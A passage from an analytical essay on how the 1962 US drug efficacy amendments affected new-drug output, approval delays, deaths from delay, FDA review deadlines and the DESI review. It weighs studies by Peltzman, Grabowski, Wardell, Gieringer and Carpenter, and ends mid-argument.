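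For each country, they counted only drugs discovered and introduced there, and compared that number with research spending about five years earlier. The table converts their results into research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars.

| Years | United States | Multiple of 1960–61 | Britain | Multiple of 1960–61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
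| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 6.7 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of developing a new drug rose about sixfold in America and nearly threefold in Britain. Dividing the American increase by the British one leaves a factor of about 2.1 for the amendments. Peltzman similarly found that research spending per drug had roughly doubled relative to its earlier American trend.

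The timing also points to the law, or at least to a sudden change specific to the United States. Most of the increase in American costs came abruptly, in 1962–66, when companies were launching drugs whose research they had largely paid for before the law passed. If companies had been running out of promising drugs to develop, costs should have risen gradually, as they did in Britain.

Grabowski and colleagues made a more careful estimate by fitting an equation to American data for 1954–74. They assumed that, without the amendments, American productivity after 1960 would have fallen at the British rate of 15 percent a year. To fit the data, they needed an additional one-time drop equivalent to a 2.3-fold increase in the cost of a new drug. When they replaced the one-time drop with the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967, the estimated increase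 was 1.9-fold. Allowing for the growing delay between research and launch lowered both figures slightly, so their estimates range from 1.8-fold to 2.3-fold. They describe this increase as more than one-third of the total increase in average costs.

The causes multiply each other, so the increase can be divided between them in more than one way. One way is to count doublings. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, and the law's factor of 1.8 to 2.3 accounts for 0.85 to 1.2 of them, or 33 to 47 percent. This agrees with their estimate of "more than one-third".

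### Two ways the British comparison goes wrong

In 1963 Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which reviewed new drugs before sale. Participation was voluntary, but nearly all companies complied. British companies also developed many of their products with the American market in mind, so tougher American requirements raised their costs too. Some of the British decline may therefore be due to regulation, and subtracting all of it from the American decline would understate the American law's effect. Grabowski and colleagues accepted this bias because they wanted an underestimate.

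They checked whether British productivity dropped suddenly around 1963 and found no statistically significant change. But they had only eleven yearly figures, and their best estimate was a drop of about 30 percent, with a slower decline of 11 percent a year before and after it. If that drop was real and due to regulation, the British trend overstates the effect of other causes. Using 11 percent a year as the baseline would raise the American law's share of the increase to a little over half.

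The last row of the table suggests the opposite error. By 1970–74 British costs had risen 6.7-fold and American costs 8-fold, so most of the difference had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's own efficacy requirement, in force from 1971, caused the late jump. They may be right, but British costs rose 2.4-fold in those four years and would have risen about 1.8-fold at their earlier rate. Much of the catching up therefore happened because British costs continued their earlier trend while American costs rose more slowly. A skeptic could conclude that the American industry ran into the same difficulties as the British industry, only a few years sooner. The American change was sudden, which makes this less likely, but the baseline for both countries is only two years, 1960–61, and a few extra British drugs in those years would change the comparison.

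The method also cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of how the FDA applied it. Officials who had just watched Congress celebrate Frances Kelsey for holding up a drug might have reviewed drugs more slowly even under the old statute.

### Where the missing drugs were

Wardell and Lasagna, both clinical pharmacologists, compared the new drugs introduced in Britain and America in 1962–71 across nine areas of medicine. By the end of 1971, 82 were on sale in both countries. Companies had launched 43 of these in Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 in America first, by an average of 2.4 years. Another 77 were available only in Britain and 21 only in America. American patients had 103 of the drugs and British patients 159, a ratio of 0.65. Because the list starts in 1962, it can't show whether America was already behind before the amendments.

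The pattern across diseases is more informative.

| Area | Sold only in Britain | Sold only in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 10 | 0 |
| Stomach and bowel | 8 | 0 |
| Lungs | 7 | 0 |
| Diuretics | 5 | 1 |
| Infections | 16 | 9 |
| Cancer | 6 | 4 |
| All nine areas | 77 | 21 |

British companies kept introducing new heart drugs, so a lack of scientific discoveries does not explain why America had fewer. The gap was also large where one would expect an efficacy requirement to matter most, among drugs whose benefits are slow to prove. A doctor can usually tell within days whether an antibiotic has cleared an infection, but showing that a heart drug prevents deaths can take years and thousands of patients. The efficacy requirement did not cause the whole gap, however. The FDA held back the newer beta blockers over a safety concern, tumours in mice. Some drugs were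 missing because no company had applied to sell them. Roche never applied to market its sleeping pill nitrazepam in America, and despite extensive enquiries Wardell and Lasagna could not establish how far regulation had influenced that decision.

America still lagged behind Britain after both countries required proof of efficacy. *The drug lag* (1989) found that in 1977–87 Britain was first with 114 new drugs and America with 41. For drugs that reached both countries, Britain's average lead was 60.7 months, against 28.9 months when America was first. The numbers of drugs available in only one country had moved closer together, to 70 in Britain and 54 in America. A requirement that both countries shared cannot by itself explain a five-year lead. The cause was more likely the amount of evidence the FDA wanted or the time it took to review it.

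### Which companies dropped out

Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that the number of companies introducing at least one new drug fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 34 in 1962–66 and 23 in 1967–71. They measured innovation by sales of new drugs in the drugs' first three years. On that measure, the four largest companies' share of innovation rose from 24 percent before the law to 49 percent in 1967–71, while their share of total drug sales stayed at about 26 percent.

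A rule that adds millions of dollars to the cost of every drug would do this, because a large company can spread the expense and survive a failure. Large companies could also avoid some of the delay by launching abroad. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries sold in Britain had appeared in America first. By 1972–74, only 8 of 28 had, and 12 were not yet on sale in America. A shortage of research opportunities doesn't easily explain this shift, because the companies had already discovered these drugs.

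The concentration among the largest companies is weaker evidence. Expensive new safety tests would have driven out small companies even without a law. The top four's share hardly changed until 1967–71, when there were so few new drugs that one or two bestsellers could have changed it a lot.

Wardell, Hassar and Anavekar (1978), in *The rate of development of new drugs in the United States*, traced 1,103 compounds that 46 companies first gave to people between 1963 and mid-1975. The companies dropped nearly 90 percent of them before applying for approval, and the FDA approved about 88 percent of the applications it received. If the law was keeping useful drugs off the market, it was mostly by leading companies to abandon them, since the FDA refused few applications. An earlier estimate was that two in three compounds failed in the 1950s. Companies may have given up more often because proof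 had become expensive or because their candidates had become worse, and we cannot tell which from the failure rate alone.

American companies also filed fewer plans to test new compounds in the United States between 1965 and 1972, while foreign-owned companies filed at a steady rate. But part of the American decline came from companies starting to test abroad first.

### The long slide in drugs per research dollar

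Drug research kept getting less productive long after 1962. *The Decline in R&D Efficiency in the Drug Industry*, published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, summarizes work by Jack Scannell and colleagues that found a long decline in new drugs per research dollar. The rate of decline was similar across ten-year periods, whatever delay between spending and approval the researchers assumed, though efficiency dipped further after the 1962 amendments. FDA figures show that approvals of new molecular entities averaged 21.2 a year in 1957–61, 21.7 in the 1980s and 23.5 in 2000–2009, even though companies were spending vastly more in the later periods.

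A single change in 1962 cannot explain a decline that went on for half a century, so something else was making drugs harder to find. This supports the British evidence that the cost of a new drug would have risen a good deal without the law. Regulation may still have contributed to the later decline, because the FDA could ask for more evidence under the same statute. Grabowski (1982), in *Public Policy and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, also blames shorter effective patent terms and official encouragement of generic drugs for weakening companies' incentive to do research. Patents protected drugs for less time on the market partly because testing took longer.

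### Between a third and two-thirds

Companies introduced 76 NCEs in 1967–71, 157 fewer than in 1957–61. If each had cost less by the factor of 1.8 to 2.3, the same research budget would have produced between 137 and 175. The amendments would therefore account for 61 to 99 of the 157 lost drugs, or 39 to 63 percent. Companies might also have spent more on research without the amendments. By one estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite, the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced in 1966–72.

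The 1962 changes plausibly caused between one-third and two-thirds of the fall, and half is a reasonable single guess. Peltzman's estimate of 100 percent is too high, because British productivity fell nearly threefold with no efficacy requirement. A share near zero would not explain the sudden American drop or why heart and lung drugs kept appearing in Britain. The range depends heavily on one control country and a short run of years.

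It also covers the whole 1962 package and the FDA's enforcement of it, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the efficacy requirement. Britain's continued lead after 1971 suggests that slow review was a substantial part of the problem.

Data on research spending for each class of drug in America and Britain would narrow the range of estimates most. If the efficacy requirement was responsible, the cost of a new drug should have risen much more in America than in Britain for heart disease, and only a little more for infections. Grabowski and colleagues wanted to make this comparison, but only the companies had the figures. Company files on compounds abandoned in the late 1950s and the 1960s would help too, because the record of compounds tested in people starts in 1963 and so can't show what happened before the rule. Researchers could also study many countries that began requiring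 proof of efficacy in different years, and check whether the number of new drugs fell in each one when its law took effect. They would have to concentrate on drugs intended only for the home market, because a company that hoped to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA wherever it was based.

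## How many patients were harmed by waiting

When a useful drug arrives late, critics of the FDA can estimate how many people died in the meantime. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

deaths from delay = patients treated per year × deaths prevented per patient × years of delay

Suppose 400,000 heart-attack survivors a year would take a drug that prevents two deaths per hundred patients. Each year of delay would then lead to 8,000 preventable deaths, and seven years to 56,000. I invented these inputs, but the total is close to the best-known estimate. The calculation assumes that all those patients would have started the drug as soon as it went on sale, and that somebody already knew it worked.

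### The beta blockers

The FDA approved propranolol, the first beta blocker sold in the United States, in 1968, three years after Britain did. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) gives these dates in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Henninger put the American date at 1976, probably because the FDA at first approved propranolol for only a few uses and approved no newer beta blockers for years.

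The large death toll concerns the use of beta blockers to prevent a second heart attack. In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, for this use, seven months after researchers published a trial showing that it reduced deaths. The agency estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer calculated that, at that rate, 4,000 to 5,800 people died during the seven months. He added that clinical evidence for this use of beta blockers had existed since 1974, and that a seven-year delay would have led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. That is several times the toll of thalidomide and the other major drug disasters combined.

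The seven-year figure is much weaker than the seven-month one. American doctors could have prescribed propranolol to heart-attack survivors throughout those years, even though the FDA had not approved that use. Gieringer conceded this in a footnote but replied, probably correctly, that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Still, the FDA was restricting what a company could claim for a drug already in pharmacies, not keeping the drug from patients. The 1974 evidence was also only suggestive, and nobody knew then that it would hold up.

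FDA officials had defended the drug lag by citing practolol as a toxic drug that Americans had been spared. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), Wardell replied that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart-attack patients. He called its toxicity small and controllable by comparison.

Practolol had by then largely disappeared from British medicine. Long-term use could damage the eyes and skin and cause scarring inside the abdomen, and its maker ended general sale of the tablets in 1975. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, roughly 100 of them severe. Doctors recognised the side effects only after patients had taken the drug for a combined 250,000 years.

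A rough calculation from these figures supports Wardell's judgement that practolol's toxicity did not settle the question for heart patients. One claim for every 250 patient-years, applied to 400,000 American heart-attack survivors, comes to 1,600 claims a year, about 160 of them severe. Many injured patients never make a claim, but saving 10,000 lives would justify even ten times as many injuries. The same risk would be hard to justify for someone taking practolol for mild high blood pressure.

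His estimate of 10,000 lives a year is still a poor measure of the American lag. Britain had given up general use of practolol four years before he wrote, so Americans were no longer behind the British in getting it. The estimate also assumes optimal use, which most drugs don't get. And it counts the same heart-attack survivors whom timolol could save without practolol's injuries, so adding the two estimates would count those patients twice. At most, practolol might have saved some of them a few years sooner.

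Americans avoided practolol because they were late and the British found the problem first, not because of the proof-of-efficacy requirement. Nobody submitted the drug to the FDA, and ordinary trials would have included too few patients to reveal the harm. Part of the benefit of a lag is that other countries test the drugs, and that part would vanish if every country waited. Gieringer made this point about thalidomide, which harmed animals in only 9 of 22 later experiments. More laboratory tests might well have missed the danger that European doctors found.

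### Gieringer's count of lives on both sides

Gieringer wanted to redo Peltzman's comparison in lives instead of dollars. To estimate the harm from delay, he took the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases that new drugs had helped to control, and asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of each fall to credit to drugs. High blood pressure and stroke accounted for about three-quarters of the total. He estimated that by 1977 new drugs were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 Americans.

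In a population of 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 fewer deaths a year. This reduction built up over 27 years, so a one-year delay in every drug would have added about one twenty-seventh of that number, or 3,700 to 7,600 deaths, to each year's toll. Gieringer therefore estimated that a one-year delay causes 37,000 to 76,000 deaths a decade, or 32,000 to 65,000 excluding tuberculosis, whose main drugs date from the 1940s.

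He multiplied this by the FDA's reported approval time for important new drugs after its reforms, which was 8 to 19 months. Eight months at the lowest rate gives 21,000 lives lost per decade, and 19 months at the highest rate gives 120,000.

To estimate the harm that American regulation had prevented, he listed the new-drug accidents of 1950–80 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people worldwide. They caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries, including roughly 1,000 of each among Americans. At the rate in other developed countries, Americans would have suffered another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries over the thirty years. He rounded this up to 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

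| Per decade | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost to delay in approval | 21,000 | 120,000 |
| Deaths and injuries that American rules prevented | 5,000 | 10,000 |

On these figures, delay does between 2 and 24 times as much harm as it prevents. Gieringer told readers to treat the result with caution, and his estimate of the harm from delay needs a lot of it. By his own account, most of the fall in death rates came from drugs the FDA approved before 1962, when delays were short. He was multiplying the delays of the early 1980s by the benefits of drugs that had mostly not been subject to them. If the later drugs did less good, the delays caused fewer deaths than he estimated.

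Wardell's article offers a partial defence. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, and drugs were saving more lives in this area than in any other. But most Americans with high blood pressure were not taking the drugs already available. Gieringer cites a survey of 1960–62 in which only 11.9 percent of people with the condition had it under control. The share reached 45 percent only after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. New drugs would have helped patients who could not tolerate the old ones, but most patients needed a diagnosis and a prescription. The FDA may be partly to blame for this too, since for years it approved the existing drugs only for severe cases, and companies could not promote them for moderate ones.

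The experts' estimates are the other uncertain input. Gieringer could check their estimate for stroke. People with high blood pressure suffered about 85 percent of strokes, and drugs cut their risk by a factor of three or four, so treating all of them would have cut stroke deaths by about 60 percent. Since 35 to 50 percent of them got their blood pressure under control between 1950 and 1976, drugs should have reduced stroke deaths by 21 to 30 percent, which is consistent with the experts' estimate. He could not check the estimates for pneumonia or kidney infections this way.

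His estimate of the benefit could be too high or too low. He credited American rules with avoiding all three of the largest disasters, although the FDA had held up only one of the drugs, thalidomide. Another was a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children abroad, and nobody had submitted it for American approval. But he counted only accidents that somebody noticed, so he would have missed a drug that killed heart patients unnoticed, as flecainide did before CAST. If the FDA kept out several such drugs, the benefit could be many times his figure.

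His result does not depend on the efficacy requirement. Officials spent the 8 to 19 months reading applications after the trials were over, and they would still need some of that time under a rule that required only proof of safety.

### Review times after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, those offering a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for other drugs, reduced to ten after 1997. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the FDA stood to lose the money if it missed its targets.

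Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost no more than about 56,000. They reached this upper limit by attributing every withdrawal since 1992 to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had no benefit. In a later paper, Philipson and Sun valued the gain to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

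Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier sales and converted it into years of life, rather than counting lives saved. Their result therefore depends on Peltzman's assumption that what people pay for a drug reflects the good it does them.

Their upper limit on the harm is also too low, because it misses most of the deaths from Vioxx. They relied on the side-effect reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and most injuries are never reported. Epidemiologists who compared Vioxx users with people taking similar painkillers in a Californian health plan estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country, about 44 percent of them fatal, or 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Even if each victim lost only ten years, that is at least 390,000 years of life, more than the highest estimate of what faster review had saved. An FDA official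 objected that these deaths came from a mathematical model, and the estimate does extrapolate from one health plan to the whole country. It is also unclear whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx. But a single error with a widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of faster approvals, so an estimate that leaves out most of that harm cannot show that the act was safe.

### Approvals just before the deadline

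The FDA approved Vioxx just before a review deadline, according to CTV News. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that 14 percent of drugs approved within two months of the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data and replied that its own count showed no statistically significant difference in withdrawals. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections and recalculated. The revised figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

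That is about 13 drugs compared with 11. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, so it is probably not luck, though the numbers are small.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with a longer series. They first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA acted. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such bunching before 1992. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 on, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, compared with other drugs.

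Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers approve the easy ones early and argue over the doubtful ones until the deadline, late approvals will have more problems even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority and how many similar drugs existed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis still left out obvious confounding variables and contained errors in the data. The bunching of approvals before the deadline is hard to dispute, but the effect on safety is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, because patients get the other drugs sooner.

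### Where Americans stand now

Wardell reported in 1979 that the United States had been the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. Now most new drugs that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency approve reach American patients first, because the FDA usually decides sooner and companies usually apply there first. Japanese patients long waited longer than American or European patients, mainly because companies applied late in Japan. The Japanese regulator's review times have come close to the FDA's.

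Americans may still be waiting longer for drugs than they would under a laxer rule. All three regulators want controlled trials before they approve a drug, so comparing their approval dates can show that one is slower than the others, but not how long patients everywhere wait for those trials.

### The price of a late vaccine

Economists had much better inputs for estimating the cost of delaying the COVID-19 vaccines, because the disease, the death rate and the number of people at risk were all known. Mulligan estimated the cost to the United States of a six-month delay. His simpler method multiplies 250,000 deaths in six months by a vaccine effectiveness of 90 percent and by $2.1 million per life, which gives $0.47 trillion. The value per life is far below the usual $10 million or so because most of the dead were old or already ill. They lost about four years of healthy life on average,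 while the general population had an average of nineteen remaining.

This leaves out what people gave up to avoid infection. Mulligan had earlier estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity costs $8.6 trillion a year and cuts private production by 25.4 percent. He scaled these figures down to match the smaller restrictions that a vaccine might have lifted.

| If a vaccine restores this share of private production | Cost of six months of avoiding infection | With deaths added |
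|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $0.51 trillion | $0.68–0.86 trillion |
| 5 percent | $0.85 trillion | $1.02–1.20 trillion |
| 10 percent | $1.70 trillion | $1.87–2.05 trillion |

The percentages in the left-hand column are assumptions, and they affect the total more than anything else. But even the lowest total is very large, and a few months' delay matters a great deal when a disease is killing hundreds of thousands of people a year.

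Mulligan's figures are better evidence of what the government gained by moving faster than usual, and they do not show that the FDA wasted six months. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December 2020, nine months after a person first received it on 16 March. Officials and the industry had predicted twelve to eighteen months. Some avoidable delay may have remained. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the journalist Brendan Borrell's account of a proposed compassionate-use programme, under which doctors could have given the vaccines to nursing-home residents while the trials finished. Borrell blamed the eventual release date on official caution, political calculation and the manufacturers' own choices.

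Mulligan also argues that a strict rule can increase the use of unproven remedies. People who cannot get a vaccine turn to alternatives, most of which the FDA does not regulate. During the pandemic, school districts closed classrooms without showing that closures were safe or effective. In one study he cites, math test scores fell by 14.2 percentage points, and full in-person teaching would have avoided 10.1 points of that drop. One adult in five skipped or postponed care for a serious health problem to avoid infection.

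When the FDA keeps a drug off the market, it spares patients that drug's failures, but some of them will turn to worse alternatives, a harm the usual accounting misses. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, Americans went abroad or to black-market suppliers for unapproved treatments. The pandemic examples are strained, because schools closed in March 2020, on the day of Moderna's first injection, when no standard of proof could have produced a vaccine in time. The other example, the surge in heroin and fentanyl deaths after the FDA had OxyContin replaced with a version that was harder to abuse, is about removing an established product. Neither shows how many patients take useless remedies while a particular drug is under review.

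### Waiting for proof and waiting for a decision

A drug can be delayed because the sponsor is still gathering evidence or because the FDA is still reviewing that evidence. Only the first kind of delay comes directly from the standard of proof.

| Case | Time spent getting proof | Time from proof to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Timolol for second heart attacks | 1974 to spring 1981 | 7 months |
| Average new drug approved in 1976 | About 6 years | About 2.5 years |
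| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | About 8 months | Under 3 weeks |
| Generic drugs in 2015 | None needed | Median of 42 months |

The 1976 figures come from Wardell and the generics figures from Mulligan. A generic copies a drug that has already passed its trials, so its maker does not have to prove again that it works. The 42-month wait for generics had almost nothing to do with the standard of proof for efficacy, and it was expensive. Drugs with one generic competitor sold for 6 percent less than the brand, and drugs with two sold for 48 percent less. After the FDA began prioritizing such generic applications in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73.

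Trials take up most of the time for new drugs, but the 1962 efficacy requirement doesn't account for all of the six years, because companies would have tested for safety anyway. Wardell thought the requirement was reasonable and blamed the way officials interpreted it. He described a trial of arabinoside-A, a drug for a brain infection, which cut deaths from 70 percent to under 30 percent among about fifty patients. The FDA normally wanted two trials, but it found a way around that rule in this case. A second trial of the same size, with half the patients on placebo, would have led to about ten more deaths to confirm the result.

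His other example concerns the FDA's 1962 power over experiments, not its standard of proof or its review of applications. The agency used that power to delay the evidence that the efficacy requirement demanded. In 1969 the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevented further heart attacks, but an FDA reviewer demanded so much additional data and so many animal studies that the company gave up. The government began its own $16 million trial in 1974. The results, reported in 1980, showed no reduction in deaths, although pooled results from many trials later showed that aspirin does protect people who have had a heart attack.

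Faster review therefore recovers only part of the lost time, and shortening the rest means approving drugs on weaker evidence. Death tolls like the 45,000 to 70,000 for beta blockers overstate how many lives that would save, because critics calculate them only for drugs that turned out to work. Suppose that seven in ten drugs with evidence as good as that of 1974 work, and that each of the other three kills as many people as a good one saves, say 8,000 a year. Approving drugs on that evidence would save an average of 3,200 lives a year per drug (0.7 × 8,000 − 0.3 × 8,000). Over seven years that is about 22,000 lives, while a calculation based only on a drug that worked would give 56,000.

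## Whether the rule kept out bad drugs more often than good ones

If the 1962 rule caused about half of the fall in new drugs, it kept roughly thirteen new chemical entities a year off the American market. Patients would have gained if nearly all of those drugs were useless, and lost a great deal if nearly all worked. The effect on patients therefore depends on the rule's selectivity, meaning how much more often it stopped drugs that didn't work than drugs that did.

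### How selective a rule has to be

Suppose companies have 100 drugs ready to sell, and 80 of them work. A lottery that blocks half of the 100 will, on average, stop 40 working drugs and 10 useless ones. Its selectivity is 1, because it stops both kinds at the same rate. A regulator who stops 90 percent of the useless drugs and 30 percent of the working ones has a selectivity of 3, but she still stops 24 working drugs and only 18 useless ones. There are four working drugs for every useless one, so she needs a selectivity above 4 to stop more useless drugs than working ones.

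The costs of the two errors matter as well. Let q be the share of drugs that work, t the share of working drugs that the rule stops, and f the share of useless drugs that it stops. As before, B is the loss from rejecting a good drug and L the harm from accepting a useless one. Leaving aside the cost of the trials, the rule does more good than harm when:

(1 − q) × f × L > q × t × B

which rearranges to:

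f / t > (q / (1 − q)) × (B / L)

The left-hand side is the selectivity. With q at 80 percent, it has to exceed 4 if a useless drug does as much harm as a working drug does good, and 2 if it does twice as much. The total number of drugs does not appear in the formula, because doubling it doubles both the gains and the losses. A defender of the rule can therefore accept Peltzman's count of missing drugs and still defend it if few drugs worked before 1962, if useless ones did a lot of harm, or if the rule was very good at telling them apart.

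### How the panels judged 24 years of drugs

The best evidence on how many drugs worked before 1962 comes from a government review. The 1962 amendments also applied to older drugs, so the FDA had to review every drug it had approved for safety alone since 1938. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to make the initial judgements, in what became the Drug Efficacy Study. An FDA order that year, reprinted by the National Academies, required every company holding such an approval to report its drugs and let it submit its best data.

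The National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists, in thirty panels that each covered one kind of drug, judged each claim on a label separately. They read the companies' briefs, asked the companies for more evidence, searched the FDA's files and added medical literature they knew of. Some ratings fell between effective and ineffective. A federal appeals court ruling, *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (4th Cir. 1972), recounts that the study called the company's drug Lutrexin "possibly effective" but found the supporting documentation inadequate. Another rating, "effective, but", was unclear enough that in 1971 the Academy had to re-evaluate the drugs that had received it.

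The evidence was often very poor. Two panels reviewed about 300 products for the heart and circulation. Freis (1970), who chaired one of them, wrote in *Cardiovascular Drugs* that several categories did not have a single well-designed controlled trial. Companies had supported many claims with a few testimonials. The panel could not find a conclusive trial of the long-acting nitrites, which doctors prescribed to prevent angina attacks (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), so it relied on published reports and its members' own experience with patients.

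That is a weak basis for a verdict, because the same article explains why experience with angina drugs is unreliable. In one careful trial that Freis describes, half the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting pills did better than the placebo. A doctor who gave angina patients any pill would have seen many of them improve. This fits the defenders' view that doctors can keep believing in a useless drug, and it also means panels relying on clinical experience probably passed some useless drugs.

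The panels were harsher about combinations. More than 50 of the products contained crude root powder or partly purified extracts of *Rauwolfia serpentina*, a plant whose active ingredient, reserpine, lowers blood pressure. Manufacturers had mixed the plant with vitamins, a barbiturate and other drugs, and Freis attributed some of these mixtures to "wishful thinking, blind faith, and ignorance". But he accepted reserpine with a diuretic, because both ingredients worked and a single tablet was convenient. He also found good or excellent evidence for many blood-pressure drugs, for diuretics and for digitalis, an old heart drug.

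Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that the study had called Panalba hazardous. Panalba, an antibiotic combination, was one of the Upjohn Company's best sellers. The FDA moved to take it off the market before the full review was published, and Upjohn sued in federal court. Panalba had been on sale for more than six years since the law changed, longer than the four years Peltzman allowed for buyers to learn a drug's value. One drug does not refute his assumption, but his sales figures could not detect cases like it.

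### What the verdicts meant

By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending, according to its *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. The history lists 3,443 products with final action completed, but that total includes the pending ones. Of the 3,276 products the agency had decided, it found 32 percent not effective.

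According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a product could count as effective if it worked for only one of the uses on its label. The study covered more than 16,000 claims, nearly five for each product, so the share of claims that failed could have been well above a third. A product was rated "not effective" if the company lacked substantial evidence that it worked. Some of the 1,051 products with that rating must have worked but never had a proper trial, so the review falsely rejected them.

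When the FDA began reviewing nonprescription drugs in 1972, its panels sorted ingredients into those that were safe and effective, those that were not, and those that were probably safe and effective but needed more testing. The agency eventually decided to take this third group off the market too until someone supplied the proof. Here a burden-of-proof rule rejected claims that the agency's own experts thought were likely to be true.

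The FDA gave the prescription drugs much more time, letting companies keep selling a product until its case was closed. It reached its final decision on one of the long-acting angina drugs, pentaerythritol tetranitrate, in July 2020, more than fifty years after the panels reported. It still lists slow-release nitroglycerin capsules and tablets among its open cases. Companies could therefore keep selling doubtful old drugs for decades but could not sell promising new ones until they had finished their trials.

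### A third of products, a tenth of new chemicals

The review failed 32 percent of the products, but Peltzman, using the American Medical Association's reviews, had classed only 10 percent of the new chemical entities (NCEs) of 1960–62 as ineffective, or 20 percent including the doubtful ones. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because the review counted products, and most new products before 1962 were not new chemicals. Peltzman counted an average of 41.5 NCEs and 298 other new products a year in 1951–62. About 80 percent of the others were combinations, and the rest were existing chemicals under new brand names.

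He also counted 516 NCEs for 1946–62, equal to about 15 percent of the number of products in the government's review. If between 10 and 20 percent of the NCEs failed, then 34 to 36 percent of the other products must have failed for the total to reach 32 percent. This estimate is rough, because some of the NCEs may not have been in the review and some of the reviewed products date from before 1946. But it suggests that an ordinary new combination was roughly two or three times as likely to fail as a new chemical, which agrees with what the heart panels found.

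This could change Peltzman's calculation a good deal, because he left out the money buyers wasted on combinations. He put total sales of these other products at about the level of NCE sales, which his figures imply were $184.5 million a year. If a third of that bought nothing of value, the waste was about $60 million a year. If it continued forever, its present value at his 10 percent discount rate would be $600 million, well above the $330–400 million a year he thought the law was costing.

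But a combination can fail because one of its two ingredients does nothing. The patient still gets the other ingredient, so the waste is only the extra price. In 1960–62 these products cost between 7 and 13 percent more than older drugs in the same category, which puts the waste at $4 million to $7 million a year, or $40–70 million in all. The actual waste is somewhere between $40 million and $600 million. The published totals don't separate useless products from products with a useless extra ingredient, so they can't be used to narrow that range. Peltzman's conclusion could reverse if most of the failures were truly useless and buyers never noticed, but it holds easily if most just had a useless extra ingredient.

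### How many working drugs the rule stopped

The rule's selectivity for new chemicals can be estimated by combining two sets of figures in Peltzman's article, the yearly flows of these chemicals and the ratings he drew from the AMA's reviews. This estimate does not come from a published study.

Before the amendments, 41.5 new chemical entities appeared each year, and he rated as effective 80 percent of those the AMA had reviewed. At that rate, 33.2 a year were effective and 8.3 were doubtful. Afterwards 16.1 appeared each year, of which 14.6 (90.4 percent) were effective and 1.5 were doubtful. If the rule caused the whole fall, it stopped 18.6 of the 33.2 effective drugs (56 percent) and 6.8 of the 8.3 doubtful ones (81 percent) each year, so 73 percent of the drugs it stopped were effective.

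If the rule caused only half of the fall, companies would have introduced 28.8 drugs a year without it. At the old 80 percent success rate, 23.0 of these would have been effective and 5.8 doubtful. In that case, the rule stopped 37 percent of the effective drugs and 73 percent of the doubtful ones. The table gives the same calculation for one-third to two-thirds of the fall, the range that the comparison with Britain supports, and for Peltzman's own view that the law caused all of the fall.

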